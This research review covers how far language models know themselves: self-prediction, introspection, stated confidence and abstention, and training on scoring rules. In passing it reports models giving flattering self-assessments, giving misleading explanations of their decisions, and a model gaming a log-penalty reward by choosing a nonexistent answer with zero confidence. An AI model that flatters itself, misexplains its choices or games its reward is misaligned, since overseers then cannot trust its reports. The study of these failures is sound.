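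An outsider might have learned just as much from the same examples. To check this, the researchers also trained a different model on them, which is known as cross-training:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the cross-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other one did, so the result can't be due to one being more capable. Too little data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the advantage was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5.

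The self-trained models could also predict how often they would give other answers, even though their training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. In a test of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after cross-training.

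In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. Its predictions were therefore not based only on what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. Partway through processing the question, a model may work out what it would answer and then pick out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models couldn't reliably predict the main character of a story they would write, or how long a response would be. They probably couldn't simulate longer responses before replying.

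Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user challenged it. But GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%, so the result gives no sign that Llama has privileged access to its own behavior.

### The objection from similar models

Song and colleagues object that language models predict similar models well. Llama may therefore predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does only because no other model is as similar to Llama as Llama itself. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and often complete a sentence differently. A close relative of Llama might give nearly the same completions, so it could predict Llama's answers by working out its own.

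Whether this undermines the result depends on what privileged access means. If it means information that an outsider can't get from past behaviour, a model that simulates its own answer has it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which a model must report on itself more reliably than any method available to someone else that uses no more computation. This standard is very hard to meet for short answers, because anyone with access to the model can give it the prompt and see what it answers.

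Self-simulation would also be of limited help in predicting whether a model will answer correctly. If a model asked for the capital of Australia simulates the answer "Sydney", it can use the simulation to predict its answer, but not to discover that the capital is Canberra. *Looking Inward* suggests that a model might also convert the probability of its simulated answer into a statement of confidence. That would help only to the extent that the probability reflects whether the answer is true.

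### Acting on a forecast without reporting it

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Ackerman tested models with games instead of asking them for a report. In one game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and it should pass the questions it is least likely to get right. In another, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and gets another try. To use this information, it has to predict what it would have answered and choose something else. Ackerman found limited evidence of both abilities in recent models.

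Games of this kind show whether a model can use a forecast, which a well-phrased report doesn't show. They still need an outsider for comparison, because a question may look hard to everyone, and another model might easily guess which wrong answer is tempting.

### What other models can predict

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' self-predictions with several kinds of outside prediction. They used nine tests of behaviour, some of which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, lied or broke a company's rules. Another measured how often the model answered questions correctly in different academic subjects. They tested nine models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them both with and without reasoning.

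Each prediction was a rate, such as the share of law questions that a model would get right. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual rates. A score of 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship:

| Source of the prediction | Average of nine tests | Success in each subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
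| The same model, asked about AI agents in general after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' average prediction about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions did better, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging removes some of the random error in individual predictions. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the models had almost no advantage when predicting themselves.

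Self-knowledge can add little to a model's predictions of its success in academic subjects, because most models do badly in the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in that test was specific to each model. Models differed much more in two tests of customer-service agents, but they saw only the beginning of each task, and the course of a long conversation is hard for anyone to forecast.

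Self-prediction added a little to what other models' behaviour could predict, with a partial correlation of 0.12. This may not be self-knowledge, because a model's predictions could reflect something about the questions that affects all models but that the comparison group's average doesn't capture. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-prediction in the leading models, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

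Models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. They predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves, by 15 points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they had seen the questions. They also predicted higher success for themselves in academic subjects. This may be one source of the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. If so, a developer might get a more realistic forecast by asking a model how a capable AI system would do.

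### Questions on which models disagree

If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, information about one helps predict the other's results, which could hide any private information each has about itself. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual and mathematical questions with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read each question, before it answered, and fitted a probe to this activity to predict whether the model would be right. They then tried to predict the same model's successes with probes fitted to other models' activity. On the full set of questions, probes fitted to the model's own activity had no consistent advantage. The models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

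Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than the other models' activity did, for all three models and all three sets of questions. On mathematics questions, a model's own activity still gave no advantage.

This difference makes sense because the difficulty of a calculation is largely visible in the problem, while whether a model knows where a minor footballer was born may depend on what was in its training text. The advantage for facts also grew in the later stages of processing, which fits the idea that it comes from the model retrieving something from memory.

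The advantage was small, however. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model to the comparison, predictions based on Gemma 2 9B's own activity had an AUROC only 0.034 higher than those from the best outside model on one set of trivia questions. They report that this closed 6.8% of the gap between the outside model and a perfect score. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, so even the predictions based on the model's own activity were barely better than chance on these questions.

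Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside models at a disadvantage. Suppose a probe has learned from the full set that when Llama's activity shows signs of success, Gemma usually succeeds too. On the selected questions, Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds, so those signs lead the probe to the wrong prediction. The results are good evidence that the models' internal activity contains some private information, but this information probably helps less in ordinary use than the results suggest. They also don't show that the models can report this information, because the researchers used probes to extract it.

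### Predicting the effect of a change

*Would this change your answer?* used cross-training, as *Looking Inward* did, but for a harder kind of prediction: a model had to predict whether an edit to its input would change its behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short computer program, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers that part of the program could produce. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

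The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions of this kind about themselves, and on the same number about each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behaviour, did about as well from the conversation transcript alone, so much of the useful information was visible to an outsider.

Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but in a narrower test in which the edit always removed a hint. *Would this change your answer?* offers two possible explanations. Privileged access may appear in some tests and not in others. Or the models may have to learn how they generally behave before any private information becomes useful, which may take more training when the questions are more varied.

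### Whether a model's own explanations are better

A model's explanation of a past answer can also help predict its future answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient was likely to have heart disease. Other models then tried to predict what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation.

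Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision. This lowered the gain for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Since roughly 30% of predictions were wrong without an explanation, the drop means about one fewer correct prediction in 100.

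Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged self-knowledge, but their experiment can't show that the explanations contained private information. The substitute explanations came from models that had no information about how the original model decided other cases. Suppose one model gives a lot of weight to age and another gives more weight to cholesterol. If each mentions the factor it weights most when it explains a decision, the first model's explanation will be a better guide to the first model's later decisions. An outsider who had seen a hundred of those decisions might also have noticed the emphasis on age, but the experiment didn't include such an outsider.

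Some explanations were seriously misleading. In a dilemma about a driverless car, GPT-5.2 let the car carry on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it had the car swerve. For the models whose figures Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

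### Reports about internal activity

The most direct tests ask models about their own internal activity. In one experiment, which Singh and colleagues later re-examined, researchers gave a model sentences describing right and wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They calculated a number from the model's activity as it read each sentence and used it to sort the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model some examples labelled by group and asked it to label new ones.

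The model could label the sentences well, but it may have been sorting them by their meaning instead of by its own activity. When Singh and colleagues changed the procedure so that the groups no longer followed the meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier that saw only a basic encoding of the words did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have produced the original results without any access to its internal activity.

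Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's activity while leaving the text the same. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern for an idea, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was considering whether anyone had inserted a thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the change immediately and linked it to shouting. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted idea about 20% of the time.

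Singh and colleagues objected that a model might notice only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain idea. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose between a change to the text and a change to their activity, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

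Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because the test requires access to the models' internal activity. A general sense that something is unusual also wouldn't explain how a Claude model could name the inserted idea. Lindsey's results are therefore still evidence that the models have some access to their own internal activity, though that access is unreliable. But we can learn little about calibration from them, since a model that can detect an inserted idea may still be unable to tell whether its answer is true.

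### Why the results differ

These studies tested different abilities and compared the models with different outsiders:

| Study | What was predicted or reported | Outside comparison | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward* | A property of a short answer | A different model trained on the same examples | 13 to 17 points for the larger models |
| *Would this change your answer?* | The effect of an edit to the prompt | A different model trained on the same examples | None found |
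| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour | Predictions about AI agents in general, and other models | Almost none |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Success, from internal activity | Other models' internal activity | Small for facts, none for mathematics |
| Mayne and colleagues | A later decision, from an explanation | Explanations from models that made the same decision | About one more correct prediction in 100 |
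| Singh and colleagues | A label based on internal activity | A classifier that saw only the input | None found |

Part of the explanation may be whether a model works out the relevant fact as it processes the question. To complete a sentence with "Fuji", it has to represent that word or something close to it, and training can teach it to report the word's second letter. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of the model contains a record of how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. Predicting the effect of editing a prompt is also difficult, because the model has to compare what it did with what it would have done with a different prompt.

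The results also depend on how strong the outside model is. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage over outside models that had no record of the original model's other decisions. *Would this change your answer?* gave the outside model thousands of examples and found no advantage. The outside model in *Looking Inward* also had thousands of examples and still did worse, but a model more similar to the original might have done as well.

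Forecasts of success probably fall between these cases. A model may retrieve a fact, or fail to, while it reads the question, which could give it private information about whether it will be right. But it can retrieve a false "fact" just as easily as a true one. Kadavath and colleagues compared models' forecasts of their own success with forecasts by other models, and *Looking Inward* describes the results as mixed but generally positive. Those models were about as capable as GPT-3. To test current models, researchers could train similar models on the same record of successes and failures, then compare their stated forecasts on factual questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

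## What agreement between a report and a choice shows

Suppose a model says it is 95% sure of one answer and stands by it when it could have declined. It says it is 55% sure of another and declines. Its choices seem to back up its reports, and it is tempting to conclude that the reports are accurate. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model's stated confidence and its later choice agree.
2. The report and the choice are independent measures, so an error in one doesn't usually appear in the other.
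3. Independent measures rarely agree closely unless both track the same fact, which here is whether the answer is right.
4. Both therefore probably track the truth.

Researchers can check the first premise by counting. Police rely on the third when they believe two strangers who report the same number plate. The second premise is the weak one. If one witness told the other the number, their agreement isn't evidence that the number is right.

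How much agreement shows depends on whether errors in the report and the choice are related. In an invented example, a model gets half its answers right. It states high confidence in 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and it chooses to stand by its answers at the same rates. If the errors are unrelated, 84% of the answers that it both reports with high confidence and stands by are right, compared with 70% when only the report or only the choice is used. If the choice copies the report, the figure stays at 70%.

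The report and the choice agree on only 58% of answers in the first case and on all of them in the second. Very close agreement between two imperfect measures is therefore a sign that they share a source. That source may be good evidence about the answer, but the researcher then has only one piece of evidence.

### What makes a model decline

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* examined where a model's reported confidence comes from, and a companion study from Google DeepMind, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined where its choices come from. The companion study gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, in four phases.

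In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded token probabilities, which they corrected by temperature scaling, and separately asked the models to state their confidence. The second phase added an option to decline and warned that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one. In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. In the fourth, they told the models how sure they had to be before answering.

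GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. A 10-point rise in its token-probability confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline, and the difficulty of the question added little to predicting whether it would decline. But declining these questions raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its answers stayed the same between the two phases, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

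The third phase used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a question. The pattern was the difference between Gemma's average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that the signal controls the choice, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in the answer. The researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The pattern they added therefore already contained a preference for answering over declining, so the change in abstention was unsurprising. Adding the pattern also made Gemma answer more often without giving it any new knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions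 it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Something other than good evidence about the answer seemed to link the models' stated confidence to their decisions to abstain.

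### Predicting the choice better than the truth

Kumaran, one of the same researchers, followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Models answered a question and then stated their confidence, without being told that they could later decline. In a separate prompt, each model saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know".

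Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each kind of confidence. One measured how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated answers the model stood by from those it withdrew. Four models answered two sets of questions without reasoning first, which gave eight comparisons. In all eight, confidence stated by choosing from ten phrases, such as "Highly likely", predicted whether the model stood by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, the typical difference was close to zero.

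Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B, showed the same pattern on four sets of questions. In 15 of 16 comparisons, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted the truth, typically by 0.16.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models abstained. The main prompt told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions fell from 72% to 35%. The gap between predicting the choice and predicting the truth remained.

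### Could a single noisy estimate explain it?

A gap of this kind doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the report. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence in half its answers and 60% in the other half, and withdraws every answer in the second group. Its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than any that Kumaran found with the ten phrases.

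Kumaran therefore considers two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, it is a noisy reading of a single truth signal, and the model withdraws an answer when the reading falls below a threshold. In the second, it also includes a separate readiness to stand by the answer, unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To choose between them, Kumaran used token probabilities as a stand-in for the truth signal. A regression removed everything in stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. If the first account were correct, Kumaran reasoned, only noise should remain, and it should predict neither correctness nor the choice. These are the median results for the eight comparisons without reasoning, along with the results of removing stated confidence from token probabilities:

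| | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the choice better than correctness by | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| AUROC for the choice, after removing the other measure | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AUROC for correctness, after removing the other measure | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted the choice but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that the second account is right and that stated confidence is closer to a report of commitment than to an estimate of truth.

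I think the test rules out less than that. It assumes that noise in the reading affects the report but not the choice. In the first account, though, the model chooses by comparing that same noisy reading with a threshold. Suppose the evidence for an answer justifies 70% confidence, and a random fluctuation raises the model's reading to 85%. The model reports 85% and keeps the answer. After a researcher subtracts the 70%, the remaining 15 points are noise, but they still help predict the choice. A single noisy estimate behind both the report and the choice could therefore produce the same pattern in the data.

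Which account is right doesn't matter for the independence argument, because under either one the report and the choice share an error, and checking whether they agree can't detect it. They also share nearly all their input, since both prompts include the same question and earlier answer.

The result about correctness is also less secure for the reasoning models. After a model reasons to an answer, the probability of the final token is often close to 100% and carries little information. In four of the seven comparisons where Kumaran had both measures, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. In such cases token probabilities are a poor measure of the model's information about whether its answer is correct, and removing their effect may leave much of that information in place.

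Kumaran also looked for the shared source inside two Gemma models. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe fitted to the activity just after an answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any prompt about declining. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the choice depends entirely on the model and the prompt, while correctness depends on facts that the model may never have learned. Still, the choice was largely settled before the model was offered it. Activity at the end of the question, before the answer, predicted the choice with an AUROC of just 0.68.

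In a steering test, Kumaran took the pattern associated with high stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 away from the remaining pattern made it withdraw more answers. This supports the view that a common internal state shapes both what the model says and what it does.

### Other signals behind confidence

A common cause of the report and the choice can also track the truth. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave models simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had more contrast. They measured confidence as the gap between the logits of the two possible answers, and looked for a pattern known from animal experiments, in which confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones as the comparison gets easier. An observer gets an easy comparison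 wrong only when irrelevant details push the evidence slightly past the boundary between the answers, so those errors come with low confidence.

The pattern appeared in almost every combination of model and simple task, and also when models judged from memory which of two cities had more people. It did not appear when models answered questions about blurred scenes full of objects, where confidence in wrong answers stayed flat or rose slightly as the picture became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that nobody knows what evidence a model uses for such a question, so they can't tell whether the signal failed or the prediction didn't apply.

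They also told Qwen 2.5 7B to withhold its contrast judgements unless it believed they had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them. The ones it kept were right 99.95% of the time and were mostly those with the largest gaps between logits, so its choices agreed with this internal signal and both tracked accuracy.

But 91.2% of the withheld judgements were also right. A 60% threshold suits a game that gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1.5 for a wrong one. In that game, Qwen's choices would have scored about 12 points per 100 questions, while answering everything would have scored about 80. Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal, which is true of which answers Qwen kept, but it kept too few. They could see both facts only because they knew which patch had more contrast.

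Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a signal in Qwen3-8B that seems to represent whether the model is on the right track. They wrote conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and compared the activity before and after the model satisfies the rule. The signal was also stronger for working code than for code with errors.

Steering the model along this pattern changed both its reports and its behaviour. When steered upwards, it more often said that a half-finished solution to a maths problem would turn out to be correct, and it less often stopped to reconsider with a word like "Wait". Steering it downwards had the opposite effects. The model's reports agreed with its persistence in both conditions, even though the researchers had set its level of confidence.

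Training can shift the signal for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word then produced the strongest signal of any option in 36% of trials, up from 21%. The trained models also wrote code with fewer comments when they had to use their word in the names of functions and variables, although the word doesn't make a program more likely to work. Fewer comments are only an indirect sign of confidence, and the experiment covered one small model.

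### A threshold and a penalty are different requests

The finding that internal confidence controls abstention is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models kept answering however large the penalty for a mistake. A model can decline to answer when its confidence is lowest and still use the same cut-off whatever the penalty.

The prompts also gave models different instructions. In the fourth phase of *Causal Evidence*, the prompt told models to rate their confidence silently, compare it with a stated threshold, and output "5" if it was too low. A model that reads "a wrong answer loses 4 points" has to work out that the threshold is 80% and that declining is sensible. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the prompt split the problem into answering, estimating confidence and calculating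 the expected score.

Telling a model the threshold doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that it declined 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure to answer. With four options, even a random guess would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer if the threshold was about 46%. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

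Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The prompt stated both a threshold and a matching score for declining. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

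Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no consistent policy could produce. This happened on up to 40% of the questions for one version. Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, and they still hardly responded to the threshold.

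The results line up roughly by what the prompt asked for and by the size of the model:

| Request | Models | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Decline if no answer is clearly right | GPT-4o and three others | Models declined their less confident answers more often |
| Decline below a stated confidence | GPT-4o and three others | Rose with the threshold, but often far from the level requested |
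| Decline below a stated confidence | Small open models | Almost none from the threshold, a large one from the wording |
| Maximize a score with a stated penalty | Ten models tested by Wang and colleagues | Almost none |

Larger models do not always benefit from partly following the instruction. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in 2026 and found that all four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

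A rise in abstention is therefore easy to misread. A developer who added Moon's extra line might believe that the model was now applying the threshold, when it was only responding to permission to abstain.

### Training on scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements wherever a model can't distinguish them from facts, and that benchmark grading leads models to guess. They argue that adding a few tests for made-up facts won't help while the main leaderboards still reward guesses, so the existing benchmarks need new scoring. The current grading could train a model to guess and to sound sure when it does. The model's words would then match its actions perfectly, even though its stated confidence would be inaccurate.

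Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by having the model give an answer and a confidence q together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward, which is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

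p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the second term makes an honest report the best one. The first term grows with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right.

The log score rewards honesty too, but it fails in this role because its penalties can outweigh the point for a right answer. These are the expected rewards for a model that reports its chances honestly:

| Chance of being right | Reward with the Brier penalty | Reward with the log penalty |
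|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, a model that has a 30% chance of being right scores better if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in a small test task, where the model trained with the log penalty chose an option that didn't exist, with zero confidence, on nearly every question. Its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. The model trained with the Brier penalty still attempted the questions, got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of 0.02.

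*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the problem in another way. It rewards the model only for the confidence it states in an answer it has already given, so the model can't improve its reward by choosing a worse answer. A developer can't show the model the correct confidence to copy, because nobody can observe the real probability that a particular answer is right, but a reward requires only knowing whether each answer was right. *RL-ARC* (2026) combined the Brier-based reward with confidence statements about the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

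Other developers train models' choices instead of their reports. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models largely ignored penalties stated in a prompt. The researchers then trained models on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. But models each trained with one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to a changing one. This suggests that models learn a fixed level of caution more easily than they learn to adjust their caution to a new penalty.

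### Whether the training carries over

A model may learn to state accurate confidence on the questions it trained on but not on others. The self-prediction studies described earlier give some reason for optimism, since training models to forecast their own success also helped with new kinds of question. Moon's results are less encouraging. OLMo 3 7B, trained to answer or decline at two thresholds, didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped declining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions often differed from those its training rule required.

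Taking the decision away from the model removes some of these problems. Moon had a program compare a corrected P(True) score with the threshold, which guarantees that the system never answers more questions when the threshold rises. But the score can still be wrong. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than the models did with the "I abstain" line alone.

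### What a trained bet still proves

A system can learn to bet well through training alone. In 2007, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali trained one small neural network to recognize patterns and a second to place high or low bets on whether the first was right. The second network took the first network's activity as input and learned to bet well from just examples and feedback on its mistakes.

If such a network bets well on unseen examples, its input must contain information about which answers are right. The linear probes described earlier provide the same kind of evidence. But the first network never had to report or use that information, and good bets don't show that it could.

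Psychologists treated bets as evidence of awareness partly because nobody had taught their participants when to bet high. A student judging strings of letters had to rely on whatever sense of being right they already had. When a developer has rewarded a model thousands of times for betting high on right answers, good bets on similar questions show that the training worked. The model may have learned to use information about its own processing, or it may have learned that it answers questions about capital cities more reliably than questions about minor footballers.

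What agreement shows also depends on training. If a developer rewards both the stated confidence and the choice according to whether answers are right, the two should agree and be accurate. If the developer rewards both according to what users like, they may agree just as well but be inaccurate. A tester therefore needs the correct answers to tell the two cases apart.

A trained model's bets are more informative when the test differs from the training. Suppose a model trained on trivia with a penalty of 4 is then given medical questions with a penalty of 9. If it declines the questions it has less than a 90% chance of getting right and answers the rest, a fixed habit of caution can't explain its choices. A researcher would still need the cross-training comparison described earlier to find out whether the model is using information that only it has.
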